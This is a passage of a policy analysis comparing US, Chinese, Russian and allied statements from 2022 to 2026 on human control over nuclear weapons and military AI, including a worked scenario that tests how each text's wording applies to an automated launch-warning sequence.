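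The change of president in Washington may explain the timing. Xi said in Lima that China was ready to work with the new administration, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). He also warned that if the United States "always says one thing but does another", it would damage its own image and mutual trust. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, read this partly as a warning to Trump, who had abandoned many international agreements in his first term. An agreement with Biden would let Xi show the next president that China was willing to make deals and expected the United States to keep them.

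China does not seem to have received anything specific in return. Neither readout mentions no-first-use. Xi complained about the export controls, and Sullivan told reporters that he would urge the next administration to keep them. The Chinese readout quotes Biden as saying that the United States did not support "Taiwan independence" and did not seek a new Cold War, but it describes his position on Taiwan as unchanged policy. The two sides could have made private promises, but nobody has reported any.

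### Comparing the readouts

Between them, the two governments published three accounts of the Lima meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry published its main readout on the morning of 17 November, Beijing time. About three and a half hours later, it added a longer explanation by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table compares the three accounts' coverage of AI.

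| Subject | The White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | "Candid and constructive" | Same | Same |
| Support for each other's UN resolutions on AI | Included | Included | Included |
| Need to address AI risks and make AI safer | Included | Missing | Included |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
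| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed the need" | Leaders "stressed the need" | Leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Missing | Included |

The Chinese spokesperson's overview contains every item in the American readout's passage on what the leaders agreed about AI, in the same order and in nearly the same words. The two governments had therefore almost certainly agreed on the whole passage. Beijing chose to leave parts of it out of its main readout, including both lines on risk, so anyone who read only that readout and the American one would conclude that China had accepted only the nuclear sentence.

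The omissions show China's priorities more clearly than the wording does. Beijing gave the nuclear promise more prominence than the general call for prudence in military AI. The nuclear promise concerns only one decision, whereas the call for prudence could apply to drones, targeting and other systems that the Chinese armed forces are developing.

The Lowy Institute suggested that the position of the nuclear sentence, last in the body of the main readout, might also reflect China's reluctance. This is weaker evidence, because the Chinese summary of common ground covers AI after several other subjects, and the nuclear sentence follows the other points on AI. The spokesperson also listed AI last among the common understandings.

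The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" matters even less, because the Chinese original uses neither word for the nuclear clause, only "should maintain". Grammatically, the Chinese can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should maintain their decision that humans control such use. The ministry's English translation and the American text both follow the first reading.

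None of the three accounts defines human control, describes how either side would put the sentence into practice, or gives a date for further talks on it. All three refer to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The 2022 joint paper used broader wording, which covered actions that inform and execute such decisions.

### Sullivan's account of its purpose

When a reporter asked how imminent the threat addressed by the statement was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two major nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

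By this account, reaching an agreement mattered at least as much as its content. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and he called human control a straightforward proposition to begin with. He hoped the two governments could build on it in AI safety and in nuclear risk reduction, which he described as a set of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which limits how many weapons states have and where they deploy them. He would not predict further steps and said it would be up to China whether to take them.

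A reporter asked him whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the understanding. He replied, "No, obviously not", and said the next administration would make its own decisions.

Sullivan still described the statement in these terms in his 2026 essay, calling it the first substantive joint statement by American and Chinese presidents on the national security risks of AI. He thought it significant because it showed that the two countries could manage risks together while competing for leadership. In *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), the London research institute Chatham House similarly judged that the statement had eased concern about automated launch decisions but was perhaps more important as proof that major powers could agree on the subject at all.

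McGuire, who worked on the same policy, accepts that the statement was "sensible and important" but doubts it can serve as a foundation for further agreements. China gave up nothing it wanted when it agreed to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. He thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept harder agreements on AI safety, which would probably limit how China develops the technology. Sullivan's hope depends on small agreements making larger ones easier. By the time he left office in January 2025, the two governments had not announced a second agreement on nuclear weapons and AI.

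### China's white paper of November 2025

China made its next public commitment alone. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, a year after Lima, the Chinese government stated that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control (quoted in the Arms Control Association's list of pledges).

The white paper covers more weapons than the Lima statement. It also sets out China's own policy, so it does not depend on an understanding with an American president who has since left office. But it is less exact about what humans should control. In Lima the two leaders agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the white paper refers to control of "relevant" weapons systems and leaves China to decide which ones those are. A missile could be under human control in the sense that operators can disable it, even if software plays a large part in the decision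 to fire.

The white paper shows that Beijing had become willing to connect human control with weapons in a document of its own, only a year after leaving the line on military AI out of its main readout.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 gave the two governments a chance to revisit the Lima statement. On the eve of the summit, Chatham House proposed that Trump and Xi reaffirm it and perhaps go further, for example by discussing how to handle a crisis caused by AI. Chinese analysts expected the leaders to focus on communication channels for military AI, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026). More detailed talks about the 2024 understanding also seemed possible.

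The visit produced few public results. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had presented Xi with a "denuclearization" proposal and had received "a very positive response", although he did not want to say that anybody had committed to it. Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. He emphasised that the leaders had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that the White House repeated two days later. Davenport notes that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. Her account of the two governments' statements gives no sign that either renewed the promise on human control.

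China ended the nuclear talks in 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. After the summit, Trump said he was holding back another large sale to the island, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Approving the sale could endanger any new talks.

Later Chinese statements about relations with Trump did mention AI. On 24 July the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to implement the "important consensus" the two presidents had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). He did not describe the consensus or mention nuclear weapons.

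### The AI safety channel of September 2026

Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September produced the first new arrangements. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Xi had agreed to use it too.

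The leaders stated a principle in Lima but set up nothing to support it. In Washington they created ways for officials to talk, but did not announce any rule about what AI may do. A channel for incidents could help if, for instance, one country's military software malfunctioned near the other's forces and that country wanted to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The published announcements do not make clear whether the channel covers military systems, which incidents count, or who would answer a call.

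The work on crisis communications also resembles an earlier American proposal. In November 2023, American officials proposed three measures, including a crisis hotline, and China gave no substantive reply. The two governments have not published enough detail to show whether they are now working on the same idea.

Xi repeated during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump continued to dismiss fears that the technology might threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi was speaking about AI as a whole and, in the remarks the press reported, did not connect the principle to nuclear weapons.

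### Bessent's report in November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been on the trip, described a new understanding on military AI in an interview with CNBC. He called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

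Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These statements would lead to very different rules. If humans had to take part in any military decision, drones could not choose targets and air defence systems could not fire at incoming missiles on their own. But if the rule applied only to launching a major operation, a commander could order an offensive and leave every later choice to software. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major".

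No joint text has appeared, and Bessent did not cite one. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The three-way Shenzhen declaration of the same day does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

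China's account of the meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. The official Chinese report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report attributes these words to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The agreement it reports is a plan of action for the "strategic stability" relationship, which Xinhua's English-language *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions.

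Bessent may still have been right about the conversation. In 2024, China's main readout left out a line on military AI that the leaders had agreed on, which appeared only later, in the spokesperson's overview. China's 2025 white paper had also committed the country to human control over "all relevant weapons systems", so Xi could have accepted something like Bessent's version without changing Chinese policy. But the public evidence also fits another explanation, that Xi made a general remark about controlling AI and Bessent presented it as an agreement about military operations.

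Even if Bessent described it accurately, the understanding is broader than the Lima statement but much vaguer. It would apply to conventional as well as nuclear operations, and launching a nuclear weapon would surely count as a major military action. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who is only on the loop, or who approves a recommendation with no time to examine it, is still involved in the decision. Bessent spoke of military decisions that the AI "makes", whereas the Lima statement places the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The understanding is also weaker in form, because both governments published the Lima sentence, while the public knows of the Shenzhen understanding only from one side, through an interview with Bessent.

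The vagueness may have made agreement possible. McGuire had argued before the Beijing summit that neither country would willingly give up the military advantages of AI outside the nuclear field. A rule that a human must be "involved" somewhere in a major operation would hardly require them to do so. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

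Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

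## What has Russia said and refused to say?

In its national report to the NPT review conference in spring 2026, the Russian government wrote that people's involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in nuclear matters. The common belief that Russia has said nothing about human control of nuclear weapons is therefore out of date. Russia made this statement alone and in its own words. It did not sign the 2022 joint paper, and it has not agreed with any other government on a sentence like the Lima statement.

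### No answer to the Western invitations

Britain encouraged other nuclear states to match its pledge in June 2022, and in May 2024 Dean made the same request of Russia and China. No Russian reply to either is known. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the national report, says that, to its author's knowledge, the 2026 statement was Russia's first of its kind. The earliest Russian text on the Arms Control Association's list came after Dean's request and concerns military AI in general. Both sources could have missed a passing remark by a Russian official, but a formal pledge would have been much harder to miss, because Western governments were asking for one and had good reason to publicise it.

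Russia could easily have answered, because its published doctrine already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, as Russian officials pointed out in the national report. Britain, France and the United States had relied on similar rules when they called their own pledge "consistent with long-standing policy". Sullivan recalled that Russia opposed such language in multilateral bodies, which suggests that its silence was deliberate, though he was not a neutral witness.

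### The comments on military AI

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, under which governments could submit their views. Russia submitted *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239* ("Document of the Russian Federation pursuant to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239"). The Arms Control Association dates this document to December 2024, which would be at most a week after the resolution. Russian officials more probably wrote it in the first months of 2025, in time for the UN Secretary-General's summary of the submissions, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, dated 5 June 2025.

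Russia accepted human control over weapons that use AI as an "important constraint", but did not mention nuclear weapons. It asked that a human operator or a "higher-level control system" be able to change how a weapon is operating or switch it off. In the Pentagon's terms, such a weapon has a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A higher-level control system could be a command post staffed by officers, but it could also be another computer.

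The comments list eight ways of exercising control. Some restrict how the weapon is used, such as limits on the types of target, the area and the length of the operation. Others are realistic testing, operator training, factory checks and supervision of disposal, which take place long before or after any fighting. Russia wanted each government to choose its own methods, which need not include direct control. A state could therefore claim human control over a weapon because engineers had tested it thoroughly and trained crews were operating it, even if nobody approved its individual attacks.

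Russia also rejected several terms that other governments use, among them "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In the Russian text, officials wrote that such categories on the whole have nothing to do with law and only politicise discussion. The Arms Control Association gives a narrower reason for the rejection, that the terms lack a clear definition in international law. The difference matters for diplomacy because negotiators could supply a missing definition. Russia did complain about a missing definition in the same document, but it was referring to AI weapons themselves.

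The Russian Federation's own English translation is faithful on these points, with two small losses. In the Russian text, the possibility of human intervention must exist in a weapon's "control loop" (*kontur upravleniya*). This uses the familiar image of the loop but requires only that a person be able to enter it. The English version has "control system" instead. The Russian text also makes humans responsible for decisions to use force, without specifying who or what makes those decisions, whereas the English makes each human responsible for "his decisions". The Russian wording is stronger because it leaves no decision without a responsible person, but an officer can be held responsible afterwards without having had any control at the time.

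Russia had already written much of this in its comments on resolution 78/241, which concerned autonomous weapons. There it dismissed "meaningful human control" for the same reason and gave a nearly identical list of methods. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, traces the position to principles that states agreed in 2019 and to a Russian working paper of March 2024. Russia developed its language on human control in talks about battlefield weapons, so its comments on the resolution were not an early nuclear pledge.

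Two of Russia's positions on military AI would be troubling if it applied them to its nuclear forces. Russia proposed reducing risk partly by giving priority to AI in collecting and processing information for military decisions. In a nuclear crisis, that would mean warning and assessment, the stages at which a false alarm is dangerous. Russia also argued that AI weapons can limit the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". The argument was about avoiding unlawful harm in conventional war, but in a missile crew, a moral objection to firing could be the last safeguard against a mistaken order. The NSCAI had worried about leaders who trust machines more than their own officers, and Russia's argument reflects some of that preference.

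Russia has kept to this position since. Vorontsov, a deputy director of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the UN Disarmament Commission on 13 April 2026 that human control was important for compliance with international law, but that states should decide its forms (Vorontsov, 2026). Russia repeated the list of methods in a working paper for UN consultations in June (Russian Federation, 2026). Neither text mentions nuclear weapons.

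### The national report of 2026

Russia submitted its national report before the review conference opened on 27 April. In it, the government noted that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then stated that Russia continuously "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field, in the translation quoted by *Messages from Moscow*. This includes "strict control" by the country's highest military and political leaders. The government added that "against the backdrop of technological progress" this approach "remains an absolute constant".

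The Arms Control Association uses a machine translation in which human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" and "strict control" becomes "strict oversight". The first difference is stylistic. The second could matter, because an overseer may watch a process that others run. But it probably comes from the Russian word *kontrol'*, which can mean either control or oversight, so neither English word deserves much weight. In its UN comments, Russia used *kontrol'* for human control and *upravlenie* for the direct control that it considered optional.

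The quoted passage does not mention AI, although "technological progress" is a fairly clear allusion to it. The pledges in the 2022 joint paper and the American posture review do not mention AI either. Russia used the present tense to describe what it already does, while the three Western governments promised what they "will" do. Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from early warning to storage, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. But the Russian passage does not specify which actions need a human. Human involvement could be "decisive" even if software carried out most of the tasks, as long as a person decided the outcome.

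The choice of words is also odd because Russian diplomats at the UN had rejected both "human involvement" and "human control and judgement" as parts of proposed international standards. About a year later, Russia centered its own statement on "human involvement and judgment", at least in English. The two positions are consistent if Russia objected to other governments judging its conduct by these terms, since using them to describe its own practice carried no such risk.

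Russia had other reasons to stress control from the top. Since it stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus, critics have questioned whether it is respecting the NPT, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer such weapons to anyone. *Messages from Moscow* points out that statements by the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, have added to the doubt. In the national report, Russia insisted that control over its weapons "is centralized in all cases" and that it does not hand control to anyone. Its assurance that the highest leadership keeps strict control also supports that defence.

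The audience may explain the timing. States without nuclear weapons had made human control one of their demands for the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil all raised it in working papers. Russia used much of the report to present itself as responsible on arms control and the United States as destructive. A sentence on human control served that purpose, and Russia could include it without appearing to accept a Western invitation.

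Russia did little to promote the statement after the conference started. Belousov (2026), the head of the Russian delegation, gave a speech on nuclear disarmament on 5 May. He discussed testing, NATO and the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, but did not mention AI or human control.

### Why Russia has not joined others

The simplest explanation for Russia's absence from the joint paper in 2022 is that the text condemned its invasion of Ukraine. Russia could not have signed that, so the explanation is close to conclusive. It also fits Russia's attachment to the five leaders' statement of January 2022, which contained no such criticism. Belousov told the 2026 conference that Russia had initiated that statement and called on the other signatories to respect it. But the condemnation cannot explain why Russia made no separate statement for almost four years. Dean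 had asked for one, and it would not have required Russia to endorse anybody's account of the war.

The break in talks after the invasion of Ukraine explains more. The five recognised nuclear powers suspended most of their joint work in 2022, so Russia lost the natural forum for negotiating common wording. Russian officials still say cooperation is impossible under present conditions. Belousov called relations among the nuclear powers "deplorable" and argued that, unless they removed the root causes of their conflicts, "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable". In its national report, Russia ruled out working on risk reduction through the group of five, according to *Messages from Moscow*, but listed measures it would continue, such as notifications and communication lines.

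This is good evidence that Russia did not want to give Washington a joint agreement during their conflict over Ukraine, but weaker evidence that it could not have done so. China broke off its nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 and still agreed to the Lima statement in November, although it had kept another channel open. By November 2026 Putin was willing to join Trump and Xi in the Shenzhen declaration, which deals with nuclear risk but omits human control. The break also does not explain Russia's silence before 2026, since a government can state its own policy without a negotiating partner.

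Russia's positions also leave few forums where the five nuclear powers could reach an agreement. It voted against Resolution 80/23 on the grounds that the General Assembly should not take up AI in nuclear command and control before the nuclear powers had discussed it, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. A few months later, it declined to work with those powers on reducing nuclear risks. If Russia holds both positions, it could postpone the subject indefinitely.

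Russia's objection to Western-led rules on military AI has the most direct evidence, because Russian officials have stated it repeatedly. They call the international summits on "responsible" military AI "destructive". One of these summits produced the 2024 Blueprint for Action. In their view, a small group of states writes standards at the summits and presents them to everyone else as finished. In the June working paper, Russia asked "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state's use of AI is responsible. It accused the sponsors of seeking "complete freedom of action" for themselves while holding back countries they considered undesirable.

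Western governments had also presented the nuclear pledge as a matter of responsibility, both in the 2022 joint paper and in Dean's request. Russia had rejected the whole idea of responsibility as a Western device, so it would have found it hard to make the pledge on those terms. The 2026 statement avoids this difficulty because Russia based it on its own doctrine.

The objection does not fully explain Russia's position. Russia raised it about military AI in general, so applying it to nuclear weapons is an inference, though a reasonable one. At least one text that Russia opposed was also not Western. Mexico sponsored Resolution 80/23, and Britain, France and the United States voted against it too. By late 2025 the United States had also turned against UN work on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Russia and the United States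 were among only five states that opposed a broader resolution on the subject in committee that November.

Russia seems more consistent in wanting a veto. It prefers to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission and in the expert group on autonomous weapons. Both work by consensus, and Vorontsov praised that rule in the Commission as a guarantee that members would take every state's interests into account. The rule would also let Russia block any standard it disliked. Russia's general position is that new restrictions on AI weapons are premature, so it has little reason to help write a standard.

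Some analysts of nuclear strategy would point instead to the value of ambiguity, since a state that keeps its procedures secret makes it harder for an enemy to plan a strike that would prevent retaliation. Russia expressed a related view in the national report, writing that it "does not view transparency in terms of absolute values" and warning that an ill-considered increase in openness could raise strategic risks. Russia also insists that each state choose its own forms of human control, which means it does not have to describe its own.

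The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Russia was writing about transparency in general. In the same report, it published detailed figures for its nuclear arsenal, although they dated from 2022. France is also secretive about its nuclear procedures, yet it signed the joint paper. A short pledge about who decides to use nuclear weapons reveals almost nothing about when or how they would be used. Ambiguity may explain why Russia's statement is so general, but it doesn't explain well why Russia went years without making one.

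The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system, to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. The system could give Russia a reason to avoid stricter wording, but this is conjecture, and Russia's statements on human control do not mention Perimeter.

The evidence suggests that Russia had different reasons for different refusals. The rebuke kept Russia out of the joint paper, and the conflict over Ukraine made a bilateral agreement with Washington unattractive. The most likely reason it ignored Dean's request is distrust of Western standards, though no Russian official has publicly confirmed this.

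### Is a statement made alone worth less?

A joint statement lets each government hold the other to its word. If Beijing automated part of its launch procedure, Washington could point to a sentence that Xi and Biden had accepted in almost the same words. Russia made its statement alone, so Moscow can interpret "decisive" as it likes without contradicting a partner. Sullivan valued the Lima statement in large part as a sign that rivals could reach an agreement, and Russia's statement gave no such sign.

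However, Russia's pledge differs less from the others than it seems. Biden and Xi did not define human control either. The three signatories of the 2022 joint paper were allies who did not fear automated launches by one another, so signing together added little reassurance. Several other pledges are also unilateral, including the British strategy, the American posture review and China's white paper. If those count as commitments, the fact that Russia made its pledge alone is not a good reason to dismiss it.

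In some ways Russia's statement is firmer than the Lima sentence. Russia published it in an official document for a treaty conference, where every other member could read and quote it. The quoted passage sets no conditions and does not depend on an understanding with a foreign leader who may leave office. It is useful evidence of declared policy because Russian officials did not have to negotiate the wording, though this also left them free to choose a description loose enough to fit whatever systems Russia already has.

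Russia's statement is less useful as a basis for further agreement. *Messages from Moscow* expressed hope that human control might become common ground at the review conference, since the other recognised nuclear powers and many states without nuclear weapons already supported it in some form. That would have required Russia to accept a text that others could help interpret. In its June working paper, Russia maintained that each state decides for itself what forms human control takes and that any exchange of information about military AI should be "exclusively on a voluntary basis".

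## What do the words cover, and what do they leave out?

Russia wants each state to decide for itself what human control means, and in practice every nuclear-armed state already does. The Arms Control Association reports that governments have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put human control into practice. Working out what a government has promised therefore starts with its published wording.

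The table compares five statements by nuclear-armed states with UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution makes demands of those states and is not a promise by them. The Shenzhen declaration is absent because it mentions neither AI nor human control. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

| Text | Human role | What the role applies to | Same sentence mentions AI? |
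|---|---|---|---|
| British strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" | "our nuclear weapons", "at all times" | Yes |
| 2022 joint paper, July | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on employment | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | the same critical actions, for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" employment | No |
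| Lima statement, November 2024 | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment" in "a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | No |

### The weight of single words

"Control" is the strongest of the human roles. A person who controls a decision can settle the outcome and can refuse. "Involvement" requires only taking part, so an officer who passes on a computer's message is involved. But an engineer can control a machine without being involved when it acts, by setting its rules in January and leaving it to run until June. In the joint paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised both control and involvement. On an ordinary reading, this requires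 a person who takes part at the time and can change the result.

"Oversight" means watching over work that someone or something else does, which is the role of a human on the loop. Resolution 80/23 uses the phrase "control and oversight", so oversight is a duty in addition to control.

The British word "political" gives the authority to politicians and excludes a general who acts alone, but it does not limit how much of the work software may do. China's 2025 white paper, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, requires human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". But a leader can be responsible for a launch he did not understand, and a launch he ordered because a computer misled him would still be authorised.

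The promise in the two American and allied texts of 2022 covers "all actions" that are "critical", but no government has published a list of those actions. Confirming that a warning is real would surely count, unlike ordering spare parts for a missile. Sorting raw satellite signals is harder to classify. It looks like routine data processing, but if the software discards a real launch, no officer will see it, and if it passes on a false alarm, it may start the whole response sequence.

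Most of what the 2022 wording covers falls under the word "informing". American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The Lima statement applies to decision-making. "Informing" adds situation monitoring and probably planning, because planners write the options a president will see, often years before a crisis. "Executing" adds force direction, which means passing orders to the forces. The 2022 wording leaves out most of force management, which includes training, maintenance and supply.

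The limits of "informing" are becoming harder to define. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI organising and analysing the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. If that succeeds, data from an ordinary ship or drone could shape what the president is told in a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon would then have to apply its promise to much of the conventional network or draw a line within it, and it has not said publicly where that line would be.

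In the joint paper, the three governments promised human control over the actions that inform a decision and the actions that execute it, but they did not state that a human makes the decision. They presumably took this for granted, since in all three countries the decision belongs to a president or prime minister. The US Department of Defense made it explicit in the posture review by referring to "decisions by the President". The Lima statement covers the decision but not the actions before or after it. The Biden administration made both kinds of promise, so on paper it covered the whole sequence, while Xi covered only the decision.

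How much of the process the pledge covers depends on what "decision" means. It could mean the moment when a leader gives the order, or it could take in the deliberation beforehand, including whether to believe the warning and which targets to hit. Neither government has explained which it meant.

Only the American texts cover the end of a nuclear war as well as the beginning. The Lima statement doesn't rule out letting software decide when to stop firing. This matters because a system that decides when to stop also decides to continue until then. Even the American wording, "initiate and terminate", leaves out decisions made during the war, such as extending strikes to new targets, unless each new strike counts as initiating nuclear use.

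The Trump administration shortened the American pledge in its 2026 report to the NPT conference. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, the United States will keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", which omits the earlier words "all actions critical to". The new wording could be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also be looser, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough, whereas the older wording required a person in every critical action. The association treats the sentence as a reaffirmation, and officials may only have wanted something shorter.

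Four of the six texts do not mention AI in the operative sentence, so they also cover other kinds of automation. Wiring a launcher to a simple timer would break the Lima statement, just as wiring it to an advanced AI would. However, the White House placed the statement between two sentences about AI, and General Assembly Resolution 80/23 describes it as made "in the context of" military AI.

### One attack under six texts

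An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Satellites pick up heat from several places in a rival's territory, and an AI system classifies it as a missile attack. The system estimates that sixty missiles will reach the country's missile bases in 22 minutes. Planning software ranks four responses and shows the president the top one, which he approves after five minutes. Some of the country's missiles may be destroyed before they can launch, so software reassigns their targets to other missiles and then transmits the order. Officers sit in the command centre throughout, but none of them examines the software's work before the next step begins.

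In the table, "covered" means the wording requires some human role at that step, and "not covered" means it does not. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how one reads a word. The table rates each text separately, although Britain and the United States made more than one of the promises.

| Step | British strategy | Joint paper | US posture review | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 | Russian report |
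|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies the launch | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI estimates the attack | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| AI ranks responses and presents one | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
| President approves | Covered | Implied | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
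| Software changes targets | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
| Software transmits the order | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |

None of the six texts excludes AI from any of these steps. At most, a text requires a person alongside it.

The government in the example has kept the Lima promise, at least on the narrow reading, because a president made the decision. It has probably kept the British and Russian promises too. It has broken the joint paper's promise, because no human took part in classifying the launch, estimating the attack or ranking the responses, and all three are clearly critical to informing the president.

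If we add an officer who glances at each result and clicks "confirm", he is involved, and under the general Pentagon definition he is even in the loop, because the software waits for his click. Whether he has control depends on facts the wording does not cover, such as whether he could have recognised a mistake and what would have happened if he had refused.

Resolution 80/23 applies to whole systems, so it covers most of the sequence. The General Assembly did not specify whether those systems include warning satellites, but it expressed concern in the preamble about flawed and misleading outputs, which suggests that it had warning in mind. It also urged nuclear-armed states to promise that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The phrase most naturally means that a machine must not launch an attack. Taken literally, it could also cover software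 that raises an alarm and presents the president with a strike option, since that software has in a sense initiated a decision, even though the president makes the choice. A government that read it this way would have to put a person between the software and the president.

Whether the pledges cover software that ranks responses may depend on the meaning of "decision". The president in the example can reject the option on his screen. But if he sees only one option and has a few minutes left, the software has largely determined his choice. If its designers never included waiting among the responses, he may not consider it.

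Most of the texts don't address how much time a leader has to decide. The joint paper does, in a separate item on giving leaders "sufficient time", and the posture review includes the same item. Nobody has defined "sufficient", but five minutes with a machine's estimate would hardly qualify. People who quote the pledge on human control usually leave this item out, although the pledge depends on it, because a leader who has no time to consider a decision cannot control it.

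A change of targets by software could be trivial or grave. If the president approved a list of targets and the software only changes which missile goes to which, his decision stands. If the software drops a target because the silos there are already empty and substitutes a city's airfield, that is a new choice about whom to kill. The Lima statement covers that choice only if the decision to use nuclear weapons includes where to use them. Automated transmission is less worrying as long as the message is copied exactly, and requiring officers to type it by hand might add errors.

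### Four hard cases

Suppose a leader decides in peacetime that missiles must fire automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the capital and the command centres stop responding. A government could argue that this satisfies the Lima statement, because a human made the decision, chose the targets and set the conditions. The more natural reading is that Biden and Xi ruled out such a system, because they affirmed a need to "maintain" control, and a leader who has been killed can no longer cancel the order. The joint paper excludes it more clearly, since nobody is involved in executing the decision, even if somebody controlled it beforehand. Russia's report refers to human judgment "on an ongoing basis", which also counts against full automation, though a semi-automatic system such as Perimeter might pass if officers on duty still had to act.

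Britain's phrase "at all times" seems to rule out programmed retaliation as well. But it would apply even in the hours after an attack has destroyed the government, when there may be no politician left to exercise control. The UK Government did not explain in its strategy what would happen then.

Most of the texts barely address a leader who delegates launch authority to a military commander. The commander is human, so Xi or an American president could delegate the decision to every submarine captain without breaking the Lima statement. The British wording is stricter because it requires political control, and an officer's decision doesn't meet that requirement unless he is carrying out a politician's instructions. The Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "decisions by the President", which doesn't literally cover decisions the president has delegated to someone else. This matters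 for AI because faster weapons leave less time to reach a leader. A government that refuses to automate the decision might delegate it instead, and the pledges would mostly allow that.

An uncrewed vehicle that steers itself after launch is a hard case for a different reason. Ballistic missiles already guide themselves, and nobody can recall them. If "executing" a decision included the flight, and humans had to stay involved throughout it, Britain, France and the United States would break their pledge every time they fired a ballistic missile. They must have meant either that execution ends at launch or that setting the target beforehand is enough human involvement.

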